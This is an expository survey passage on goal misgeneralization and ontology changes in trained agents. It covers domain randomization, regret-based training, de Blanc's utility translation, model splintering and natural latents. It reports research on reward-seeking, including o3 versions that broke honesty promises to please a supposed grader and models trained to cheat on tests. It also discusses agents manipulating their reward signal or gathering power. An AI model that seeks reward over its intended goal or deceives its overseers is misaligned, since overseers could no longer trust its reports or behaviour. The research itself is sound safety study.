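Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in small mazes, with shares of distinguishing levels ranging from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also tested 0% and 100% for comparison. Two of the mazes resembled Langosco and colleagues' games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In the other, ordinary levels held 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels held 10 keys and 3 chests. In a third maze, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and reaching the dish was the proxy goal.

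With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal in the corner maze and the key maze, and until about 1% did in the dish maze. Agents in the corner maze could therefore lose several per cent of their training return and still go to the corner. Training for much longer made randomization only slightly more robust in the dish maze.

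The regret-based methods used one of two adversaries. The first stored the randomly generated levels on which the agent's estimated regret was highest and trained the agent on them. The second also made small random edits to stored levels, so it could produce many similar ones. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods avoided the proxy when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas randomization needed 10%. The best combination, the editing adversary with an exact calculation of regret, was robust in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including one in 100,000.

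Calculating regret exactly requires the highest possible return on each level, which a program can work out for a small maze but not for a warehouse. The practical method subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved on that level. This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well there. For example, if an agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in a maze and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. In the key maze, this bias made the editing adversary do worse than plain randomization. The same estimates harmed the simpler adversary less, apparently because it had less freedom to act on them.

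When the share of distinguishing levels is exactly zero, an adversary that can only replay existing levels cannot find one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the editing adversary work even then by allowing edits that could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, such as moving the cheese out of the corner. The parcel robot's designers therefore need not foresee the problem with green, as long as the editor can change the pad's colour.

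### Features that no level varies

The second theorem covers deployment on levels that the adversary can choose, which do not include a physical warehouse. In every level that a simulator produces, a program draws the camera image and computes the physics, and the reward function reads stored numbers. Being simulated is the most general feature these levels share, and the one that no simulator setting can change.

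Let the intended goal be to put parcels on pads wherever the robot is. Let the proxy be to put parcels on pads in a simulation, with no preference about anything outside it. The two goals call for the same behaviour in every level $\xi$ of the set $\Theta$ that the simulator can produce. A robot that pursues the proxy perfectly therefore has

$$\text{Regret}_{\xi}(\pi)=0\quad\text{for every }\xi\in\Theta$$

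and no adversary, however capable, can expose it. Every level is non-distinguishing, so $\alpha$ is zero for any mixture, and going from a thousand scenes to a billion changes nothing. An editor is no help either, since whatever it changes, the result is another simulated scene.

This argument also applies to shared features that designers could vary but have not thought of. If every simulated pad lies flat on the floor, no level separates "pads" from "pads on the floor", and the robot may behave strangely at a site with a raised pad. Designers can fix this once they notice it. Chen and colleagues' guarantee for skills also fails when the range of levels does not include the real environment. For skills, engineers can widen the range of friction values until it includes that of the real floor. They cannot vary "being simulated" in the same way, because every level in the simulator is simulated.

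Including some real episodes in training would make the real warehouse one of the levels, so a robot that stopped trying to deliver outside the simulator would occasionally lose reward. Developers would again have to measure real deliveries, though, and the change would remove only one feature that the training levels share. Every level, real or simulated, would still have something that scores the robot, while ordinary working days may not.

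The parcel robot will not necessarily stop caring about parcels when it reaches the warehouse. A network that pursued pads only in simulation would need to represent the difference between simulation and reality, which earns no extra reward. A bias towards simple solutions would favour the goal without that condition. A more likely problem is a goal that has no such condition but depends on something that exists only in the simulator. In either case, the protection comes from the learner's biases, and the variety of levels does not directly contribute.

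### Whether variety leaves only abstract features

A defender of randomization can reply that it helps correct the goal indirectly. If colour, texture, lighting, size and friction all change from one scene to the next, the robot can rely only on abstract features, such as one object resting on another, which are the same in a simulation and a warehouse.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the best formal support for this reply. It describes an environment as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, in which an agent makes a decision to maximize some utility. A shift is an intervention on a variable, such as moving an object or adding noise to a measurement. The paper proves that if an agent has low regret after every shift, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. For small regret,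 the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and an agent with zero regret yields an exact model. The result holds for almost all environments that meet the paper's conditions, and the only exceptions have finely tuned probabilities.

The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose the parcel robot must choose a bay before it can see the pad, which is in the left bay with unknown probability $p$ above one half. An experimenter announces that, with probability $q$, someone will move the pad to the right bay whatever its original position. The pad is now in the left bay with probability $(1-q)p$, so a perfect robot goes left until that falls below one half. If it switches at $q = 0.375$, then $0.625p = 0.5$, and the experimenter has recovered $p = 0.8$ from the robot's choices alone. With many mixtures of interventions, Richens and Everitt recover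 the whole network, including causal links between variables that the agent never observes.

This partly supports the reply. A robot that delivers reliably after someone repaints the pad, moves the mat or dims the lamps must have information about which of these changes affect a delivery. Colour does not, so the robot cannot be treating green as the mark of success. There is also evidence that networks can learn such structure from narrow training. Richens and Everitt cite a network that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data.

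However, the theorem assumes an agent that already copes with all the shifts, and does not guarantee that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent may need to know whether one variable causes another even when its training data cannot show this. The parcel robot is in a similar position if green and the pad always go together.

They also exclude shifts that change the set of variables. An intervention can change a parcel's stored position, but it cannot turn that stored position into a physical parcel. Going from a simulator to a warehouse may be a change of this kind, depending on how one describes the variable. If the variable is "where the parcel is", it has a value in both places, and the move looks like another shift. If it is "the number in the simulator's memory", it does not exist in the warehouse. A program produced the robot's experience, and the theorem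 cannot settle which of the two variables the robot has learned about, because it works with whatever variables its user writes down.

A robot's knowledge of how the world works also doesn't determine its goal. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function defined over the same variables. They suggest this may explain how narrow training produces general competence. It also means that the robot's model would be as useful for finding green things as for finding pads.

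*General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up by Richens and colleagues, drops the restriction to single decisions that do not alter the environment. If an agent receives goals as inputs and can achieve a wide range of them over many steps, its policy must contain a model that predicts how the environment responds to its actions. Longer goals require a more accurate model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete observations and to randomness. These results are again about competence. The agents are given their goals, so the results do not show what an agent will pursue when it has had to infer its goal from reward.

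### Variety and reward-seeking

The reply also assumes that the abstract features left after heavy variation are the ones designers want. But one feature left in any training program, however much its levels differ, is that some behaviour earns reward. An agent that understood this could pursue reward directly.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This could happen because a trick that works on only one task has fewer chances to earn reward when training covers more tasks. If 10,000 episodes are spread evenly over 10 tasks, the trick can earn reward in 1,000 of them, but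 if they are spread over 1,000 tasks, it can earn reward in only 10. A habit that works on every task can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes in both cases.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is rare at first, enough variety in training makes it dominant by the end. The threshold for dominance is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of initial frequency against variety, so if reward-seeking starts out rarer by some factor, multiplying the variety by a corresponding factor makes up for it.

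A trait can also spread without helping the agent. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small policy whose reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait still became more common, at a rate that matched the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its correlation with success. When no action had the trait, training could not change how common it was. Reward-seeking is therefore less likely to develop in the parcel robot's network, which has no input for reward, than in a robot built on a language model.

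Varying the simulator favours any goal that works generally, which may include the intended one. "Put the parcel where the instruction asks" earns reward in every warehouse, just as "do whatever scores well" does. The prediction therefore supports the idea that variety removes narrow proxies such as green, but variety does not help to choose between the intended goal and reward itself. Minimax regret doesn't help either, because a competent reward-seeker by definition earns the highest available reward on every level, so its regret is always zero. Designers could try to build a level in which seeking reward conflicts with what they intend, but the training signal in that level would favour the reward-seeker.

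Højmark and colleagues give this as their reason for doubting that a wider training distribution would remove reward-seeking. They therefore create the conflict by changing what the model believes about its grader, rather than by changing the reward function. They train two copies of a language model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then take the same test, in which they can finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. The more the copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more the model is seeking reward.

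They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while preferences between other authorities changed little. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

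In these results, reward-seeking grows with more reinforcement learning, which isn't quite what van der Weij and colleagues predict. Testing their prediction would require training several models for the same length of time on different numbers of tasks. The effect may also be specific to some training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a training-course project, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

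### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If none of the available training levels separates the goals, designers can try to limit the damage after deployment. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let an agent ask a supervisor to choose its next move when it was unsure. They used CoinRun, where agents learn to run to the right instead of to the coin. Their agent had trained with the coin always at the right end, and its supervisor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places.

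The agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. Asking always improved its results. But it mostly asked at the wall on the far right, after it had run past the coin, and rarely when it came upon a coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it became uncertain only when the level failed to end as expected.

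They then trained a separate program to recognize unusual observations from either the raw image or the agent's internal features. Both versions did better than relying on the agent's uncertainty, though the raw-image version was only barely better. Neither beat an agent that asked at random moments, which clearly outperformed the uncertainty-based methods and roughly matched the best of the others. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

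To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help, which would be impossible in a real deployment. Both did far better than every other method. One received the raw image and asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were, apparently because the features contained no usable information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's training had left its features without information about parts of the world that did not matter for its reward. This is not true of every agent with a wrong goal, since Mini and colleagues' maze network did represent its cheese.

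Domain randomization makes it harder to detect when a robot fresh from a simulator should ask about its goal. An alarm that compares camera images with simulated ones might go off constantly in a real warehouse, where everything looks slightly different. An alarm based on the robot's internal features might never go off, because randomization trains the network to ignore differences in appearance and treat the warehouse as one more training scene. If the designers varied the lighting and walls but always left the pad green, the network may also discard the pad's other properties, and then an alarm based on its features would miss a blue pad. Random checks don't depend on the robot's features. A supervisor who inspected one delivery in fifty would eventually find a parcel on the doormat, but only after some had already been left there.

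## Goals defined over things missing from the new model of the world

A supervisor who finds a parcel on the doormat can tell that the delivery failed, because the parcel is in one place and that place isn't the pad. But suppose a sack of rice tears on its shelf, and a fifth of the rice spills along the aisle as the robot carries the sack to the pad. The robot's reward function needs a single stored position for each parcel, and no single position describes this rice, so the function has nothing to check.

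An *ontology* is the set of entities and states an agent uses to model its world. The simulator's ontology contains rigid boxes with exact positions, but a model that predicts where the rice goes needs grains and cloth as its basic entities instead of parcels. Replacing a model with one that has different basic entities is an *ontology change*. A goal that refers to the old entities may have no defined value on the new states. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

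This failure differs from a false belief or a wrong goal. Lionel Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. The drone has a good goal, and a better map would fix the problem. In goal misgeneralization, the agent has a wrong goal, and scoring its behavior with the original reward function reveals this. The robot with the torn sack may have the goal its designers intended and know where every grain lies, but it still can't tell whether it has made a delivery, and its designers may not know either.

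This problem can arise without any change in the warehouse. Sacks may have leaked there for years, but the trouble starts when the robot adopts a model that can represent leaks. Engineers can often decide when to update a robot's model, so they can check beforehand how the update would affect its goal. They don't have this opportunity with goal misgeneralization.

The trained parcel robot is a network with fixed weights and no separate list of entities. The problem is clearest in a different design, where the robot plans with an explicit model of the world and a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state of that model.

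### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc's example is a machine that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on how atoms move. Engineers then give it a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the new model lacks what the goal was defined over.

One solution is to define utility over sensor readings, whose format stays the same whatever the agent believes. AIXI, a theoretical reward-maximizing agent, does this. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may learn to manipulate.

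He proposes a translation instead. Let $O_0$ be the set of old states, $O_1$ the set of new ones, and $U$ the utility function on $O_0$. The agent builds a map $\varphi$ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state $s$ is then

$$(U\circ\varphi)(s)=\sum_{i\in O_0}\varphi_{is}\,U(i)$$

where $\varphi_{is}$ is the probability that $\varphi$ gives to old state $i$. The map runs from new to old because $U$ accepts only old states. The agent translates its present situation back into the terms it used to think in and looks up the value there.

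Everything then depends on how the agent chooses $\varphi$. De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the probability of every next state, and another matrix, $A$, holds the probability of every sensor reading in every state. Both models describe the same reality, so each should be able to simulate the other. The agent can take a new state, translate it into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back with a second map. De Blanc writes this second map as $\varphi^{-1}$, though it need not be a true inverse. The round trip should give the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The agent therefore picks both maps to minimize

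$$\sum_{x}D\!\left(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi\right)+D\!\left(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi\right)+\sum_{x}D\!\left(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1}\right)+D\!\left(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all states. It measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two sensor terms that makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the version here follows his description in words. The names of the states don't affect the result, so if the new model were the old one with its states relabelled, the best $\varphi$ would undo the relabelling.

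### The corridor that turns out to have five cells

De Blanc tried this on a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting values and published the best map it found from the new cells to the old ones. The new first and second cells clearly match the old first and second, the new fourth matches the old third, and the new fifth matches the old fourth. The new third cell is split almost evenly, with a probability of 0.503 for the old second cell and 0.496 for the old third.

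The robot's goal was to stand at the right end, so its old utilities were $(0,0,0,1)$. Only the new fifth cell translates to the old right end, so the new utilities are $(0,0,0,0,1)$. The robot should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, which is the intuitive result.

Now suppose its goal had been to stand in the third cell. The old utilities are $(0,0,1,0)$, and the new ones are $(0,0,0.496,1,0)$. The robot walks past the new third cell, which has a utility of about 0.5, and stops in the fourth, which has a utility of 1. If the designers had put a charging plate in the third cell from the left, they would be surprised to find the robot one cell past it.

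"Third from the left" and "next to the right end" described the same cell in the old corridor, but they describe different cells in the new one. The criterion favors "next to the right end" because it scores one step at a time. If $\varphi$ had sent the new third cell entirely to the old third, the translated model would predict that a single step to the right reaches the end, which never happens. Nothing in $U$ recorded which description the designers had in mind, so the criterion would favor the same one even if they meant to count from the left.

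The value of 0.496 is also hard to interpret because it looks like a probability. It reflects how badly five cells fit into four, not uncertainty about the robot's position, which the robot knows exactly. In the published matrices, a step right from the new third cell always leads to the fourth, but the round trip through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only 0.36, and gives 0.50 to the far end, two cells away.

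Graded goals translate better. If the old utilities were $(0,1,2,3)$, so that the robot's goal was to be as far right as possible, the new ones are about $(0,1,1.5,2,3)$, which still rise with every step. One critic of the method worried about maps that lump ten new positions into a single old one. The translated utility would then be flat across those ten positions, and the robot would have no reason to move among them. The corridor avoids this because its third new cell is split between two old ones and gets a utility between theirs. The critic proposed that designers supply preferences about the translations themselves, such as a preference for smooth ones.

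De Blanc did not present the method as a finished solution. The search found several local optima, so another run could have given the robot a different goal. The method takes too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the robot keeps the same sensors and motors. A robot moved from a simulator to the real world still gets camera images in the same format, but the method would no longer apply if engineers replaced its gripper.

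### From rigid boxes to torn sacks

In a simulated warehouse with rigid parcels, a sack has one position and all of it moves together. The new model of the real warehouse represents the sack as thousands of grains and a piece of cloth. Translating between the two models is easy while the sack is intact, because the grains stay together and behave like a rigid object.

The torn sack has no equivalent among the old states, because they all predict that a push moves the whole sack, and a fifth of the rice now lies in the aisle. Suppose the best available $\varphi$ gives 0.8 to "sack on the pad" and 0.2 to "sack in the aisle". The delivery is then worth 0.8, which a customer who ordered rice might accept. But if the parcel were a sterile medical kit with a split seal, the customer would reject it. The criterion for $\varphi$ does not capture this difference, because it considers only how things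 move and what the sensors report.

Damage is a harder case. If the robot drops a box of wine glasses onto the pad from a metre up, the new model represents the broken glass, but the nearest old state is "box on the pad", which has value 1. The old model had only rigid bodies, which can't break, so the designers had no reason to include damage in the goal. More generally, if $\varphi$ sends two new states to the same distribution over old states, they must have the same value under $U\circ\varphi$, whatever $U$ is. The method carries over old preferences, so it can't add one that the old model had no way to express. This robot would be indifferent between setting the glasses down and dropping them, so even a slight preference for speed would lead it to drop them.

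### The diamond maximizer

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worked through a larger case, which Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* sets out in detail. The task is to design an agent with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Giving AIXI a goal about diamonds fails. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its sensor readings, and it treats them as black boxes. One program may contain an accurate model of every atom on Earth, but there is no general rule for identifying which parts of it represent diamonds. Designers could instead give AIXI the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds, but it would then arrange for its webcam to show them.

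Yudkowsky therefore restricts the hypotheses. In his example, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent considers only universes of classical atoms, and in each of them it stores a carbon atom as an object of type 6. Its utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. This count is well defined in every universe the agent considers, so the agent seems to have the right goal.

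The agent can only represent universes made of classical atoms, so it cannot represent the real one. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it looks for the simplest classical universe that would produce them. That universe contains a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the number of diamonds outside the computer and ignores the diamonds in front of it, which are only simulated according to its theory. Whether simulated diamonds ought to count is a separate question.

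Yudkowsky describes this agent as caring only about diamonds whose carbon atoms are fundamental. The description is exact. Consider a second agent that does believe in nuclear physics but assigns the same utility $c$ to every outcome in a nuclear universe. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$\text{EU}(a)=P(\text{nuclear})\cdot c+\sum_{h\in\text{atomic}}P(h)\,U(h,a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which one is best. Even if the agent is 99.9999% sure that the universe is nuclear, only the remaining possibilities affect its choices, so it makes the same choices as an agent that thinks nuclear universes are impossible.

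People would expect the agent to notice that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and to keep making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this step *utility rebinding* and wrote that nobody had a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's $\varphi$ is arguably a candidate for small models, but it doesn't extend to an agent that reasons about whole universes.

Rebinding may also involve choices that physics can't settle. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds, so an agent that has just discovered neutrons has to decide whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as diamond. Yudkowsky compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the parts of a human mind. People who once thought only in terms of whole persons have to decide which of those parts mattered.

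He also expects the problem to arise long before an AI system discovers new physics. A realistic agent would use models at several levels, representing wings when it designs an aeroplane and atoms when it does chemistry. Adopting a more efficient way to represent diamonds would then be enough to leave its goal referring to something missing from its model. This milder version of the problem already occurs in robots whenever engineers replace one kind of world model with another.

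### Whether an agent would ever face the crisis

In an informal LessWrong post from October 2011, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, ranked the ways a translation can go wrong. He thought an agent whose utility function became so scrambled that it could no longer influence the result would be fairly safe, because it would probably do nothing. He considered the most dangerous translation to be one that resembles the old goal with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to notice the change.

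Several readers disputed the claim about inaction, and the expected-utility formula supports them. An agent that finds nearly every outcome equally good still acts on any small chance that its actions matter. One reader argued that an AI that cares only about a dust speck on a distant planet that almost certainly doesn't exist would still gather as much power as it could, in case it did. Another pointed out that an agent's subsystems might keep working, and even take over, after the overall goal stopped guiding them. For example, the routine that keeps a warehouse robot's battery full would still run after "deliver" had lost its meaning.

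A more basic objection to de Blanc's picture, raised in the same discussion, is that an agent can never abandon its ontology if designers write both its beliefs and its utility function in that ontology. The agent either becomes more and more confused or explains the new evidence in the old terms. In both cases its utility function applies as well as before, so there is no crisis.

The argument is correct about such agents, including the diamond maximizer, which never has to reinterpret "carbon". But the failure remains in another form, as the same reader conceded, because the goal may no longer correspond to reality in the way the designers intended. The parcel robot with fixed weights similarly can't adopt a new ontology, so it will process a torn sack with the features it learned from rigid boxes and act confidently on the result. De Blanc's agent at least reaches a point at which someone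 could notice that its goal needs attention.

The reader also thought designers were unlikely to write beliefs and goals by hand. An advanced system would more likely learn both, and if its values extended sensibly to many new situations before an ontology change, they would probably survive the change too. The corridor example gives some support to this, because a robot that had encountered corridors of many lengths would have learned whether to count from the left or from the right. The crushed glasses are evidence against it, because a robot could not learn about breakage from any number of rigid-body scenes.

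### The pointers problem

The designers' own ontology is no more fundamental than the robot's. The alignment researcher John Wentworth centred his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* on this point. A *latent variable* is something that a model uses to explain observations but that is not observed directly. Trees, other people's happiness and the positions of atoms are all latent variables in a person's model of the world, and Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on such variables.

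Those values concern the real state of things. Someone who wants a missing friend to be happy wants the friend to really be happy, even if they never find out. An AI system that learns only from people's judgments can miss this. Wentworth imagines one that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person won't notice a massacre that the pictures leave out, so the system may learn to treat massacres as bad only when they reach the news.

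It may not be possible to correct the system by aiming it at the real thing, because a latent variable may not stand for anything real. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. He defines the pointers problem as finding which features of the world, or of another agent's model, correspond to the variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means. An AI system that plans with the person's own model will make that model's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on.

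"Delivered" is a latent variable in the warehouse manager's model. The manager infers it from a scan at the pad and the lack of complaints, and has never had to specify how much rice must arrive. Even a robot with a perfect model of grains and cloth would be pursuing a goal that the manager's model defines only loosely.

Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth borrowed the name, replied that no outside formula should settle the correspondence. People have often discovered that something they cared about did not exist, and they have views about good and bad ways to respond. Demski wants the AI system to learn those views, and to rely on both the person's values and the beliefs the person would accept on reflection. Wentworth still thought a general method for matching variables probably exists, as long as it can report failure in cases like the ghosts.

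A reviewer of the essay suggested building the translation into the agent's beliefs from the start. Designers would define the reward on one coarse model and leave much of that model's behaviour unspecified, so that many different worlds could fit. Every detailed hypothesis the agent considers would have to include a map from its states to the coarse model's states, consistent with how the coarse states can change. Each detailed state would then have the reward of the coarse state it maps to. This is de Blanc's composition again, except that the agent has a map for every hypothesis before it sees any evidence, so it always has a goal. The agent would still have to choose among maps. Two hypotheses might predict exactly the same observations while one maps the torn sack to "delivered" and the other to "not delivered", and no experiment in the warehouse would favour either.

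### Model splintering

Armstrong later put that ambiguity at the centre of his own account. He describes a model as a set of features, a set of environments in which the model is roughly valid, and probabilities that connect the features. A *refinement* is a better model that covers at least the same environments. If $q$ is the map that takes an environment described in the refined model back to its old description, a reward function $R^*$ on the refined model is a *refactoring* of the old reward $R$ when

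$$R^*(e)=R(q(e))$$

for every refined environment $e$ that has an old description. The condition leaves $R^*$ free everywhere else. *Model splintering* happens when several natural refactorings agree on the old environments and disagree on new ones.

Suppose the robot's refined model records the positions of the cloth and the rice separately. One refactoring, $R_1$, gives 1 if the cloth is on the pad. Another, $R_2$, gives 1 if all the rice is on the pad. They and any mixture $wR_1+(1-w)R_2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, give the same value for every intact sack. For the torn sack, $R_1$ gives 1, $R_2$ gives 0 and the mixture gives $w$, so the old goal is compatible with every value from 0 to 1. De Blanc's method would return one of these numbers, while Armstrong's shows the robot that the old goal doesn't determine which one to use.

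Refining a model in stages can hide the fact that several goals fit the training. If the parcel robot first uses a model that records only colour, and extends it from the training scenes to the whole warehouse, its goal becomes "find green". Adding shape to the model later does not change this goal. If the robot had gone straight from the training scenes to the full model, it would have found that "green" and "rectangular" fitted the training equally well. Armstrong concludes that an agent should always compare a refined model with the original training environment, not with the latest version of its goal. Splintering is close to goal misgeneralization, since in both cases several goals fit the training.

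The weak point of Armstrong's definition is the word "natural". Without it, every goal would always splinter, because "deliver parcels, except for the one that arrives next Tuesday" also fits everything in training. Armstrong relies on some notion of simplicity to exclude such goals, and admits that his definition contains many vague terms.

When a goal does splinter, Armstrong suggests caution. The robot could rate each outcome by the lowest value that any natural refactoring gives it, so the torn sack would count as 0 and the robot would avoid carrying it. It could also ask someone.

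### Asking the designers

Yudkowsky argues that an agent may not be able to find out what its goals now refer to by asking its programmers, because the instruction to consult them is itself part of its goal system. If the agent's old model described programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, the agent may not know whom to ask. A warehouse robot could have the same trouble if its simulator represented staff as upright cylinders and its new model contains coats, trolleys and people bending down.

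The objection is less damaging for a robot than for Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer, because the robot needs only one reliable channel, not a theory of what people are. Engineers could define that channel by its sensor signal, such as the input from a particular keypad, which keeps its meaning when the robot's model of the world changes. But this is AIXI's solution on a smaller scale, and it has the same flaw. A capable agent whose goal is a certain keypad signal might press the keys itself, so the method is safer for a robot that cannot reach them.

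The agent also has to recognize when to ask, which the CoinRun agents with a supervisor did badly. A leak is conspicuous, but the crushed box is a harder case because it looks like an ordinary success in the old model of the world, so nothing would prompt the agent to ask.

People may not have an answer either. *Implications of automated ontology identification* considers a system that learns from a finite set of questions people can answer confidently, then answers much harder questions about the same things. If translating concepts into a new model depends on human values, and the examples cover only facts, it is unclear where the system would get information about those values. For example, a thousand labelled pictures of intact sacks don't show how much a split seal matters.

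One response in the discussion is that the translation needn't cover everything. A system could label hard cases ambiguous and choose only plans whose outcomes clearly meet the goal. The parcel robot would put a tub under the torn sack before lifting it, or leave the sack on the shelf, so nobody would have to decide how much rice makes a delivery. Some parcels would go undelivered, however, and the approach works only if the system recognizes the ambiguity, so it would not save the wine glasses.

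### When a translation is guaranteed to exist

Wentworth has since proved, with David Lorell, when a concept is sure to have an equivalent in another model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may explain those predictions with quite different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable $\Lambda$ has to account for everything that connects the two parts, a condition called *mediation*:

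$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

Alice wants to be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be certain exactly when her variable also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either part alone is enough to work out its value:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

Here $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after observing $X$. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

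Bob's variable satisfies mediation, so whatever the two parts have in common must pass through it. Alice's variable can be read off from either part, so it belongs to what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since both satisfy mediation. Alice's variable is a function of each of these only if it meets the redundancy condition.

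Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about a distant one. Any model that makes the same predictions about two chunks of gas, and explains why they are related, contains the temperature in some form. So quantum mechanics may be less of a problem for the machine in de Blanc's paper than it seemed.

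The same reasoning applies to an undamaged parcel. You can tell where a rigid box is from either half of it. Given the box's position and orientation, the scuffs on one half are unrelated to those on the other. A new model with thousands of points on a flexible surface should therefore still contain the box's position, if it agrees with the old model about how intact boxes behave. The torn sack fails the test because you can't tell from the rice on the pad where the rest has gone.

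The theorem also covers cases that satisfy its conditions only approximately, as real cases do. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, so knowing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

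Lionel Levine's survey calls natural latents "a first answer" to the problem of translating between models, and mentions Eisenstat's theory of condensation as another approach. The natural latents theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it inside a large network, the same difficulty that made AIXI's programs useless to the diamond maximizer. It also covers only the parts of the world that the old model got right. And the translation preserves the old goal, including its omissions, so a robot could correctly locate a crushed box in its new model and still count the broken glasses as delivered.

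## Whether a goal about simulated things extends to real ones

Suppose the translation between models is perfect, so that every parcel in the robot's old model matches a cardboard box in the new one. A sceptic can still doubt that the robot's goal covers the boxes. The robot learned to put parcels on pads over millions of episodes, none of which contained any cardboard. Its goal may therefore be only about the things in those episodes, which real boxes merely resemble.

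1. The robot formed its concept of a parcel entirely by dealing with simulated parcels.
2. A concept refers to whatever regularly caused the thinker to apply it while it was forming.
3. What regularly caused the robot to apply its concept of a parcel was a kind of data structure in the simulator's memory.
4. So the robot's concept refers to data structures of that kind.
5. A cardboard box is not such a data structure.
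6. So a goal about parcels, in the robot's sense of "parcel", leaves real parcels out.

Here the robot's *concept* of a parcel is the state that its network reliably enters when a parcel is in view and that the robot's choices depend on. The concept *refers to* the thing in the world that it is about. According to the argument, that thing is the simulator's stored position, one of the five candidate anchors. The argument uses only the robot's history and no test of behaviour.

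### Where the premise about causes comes from

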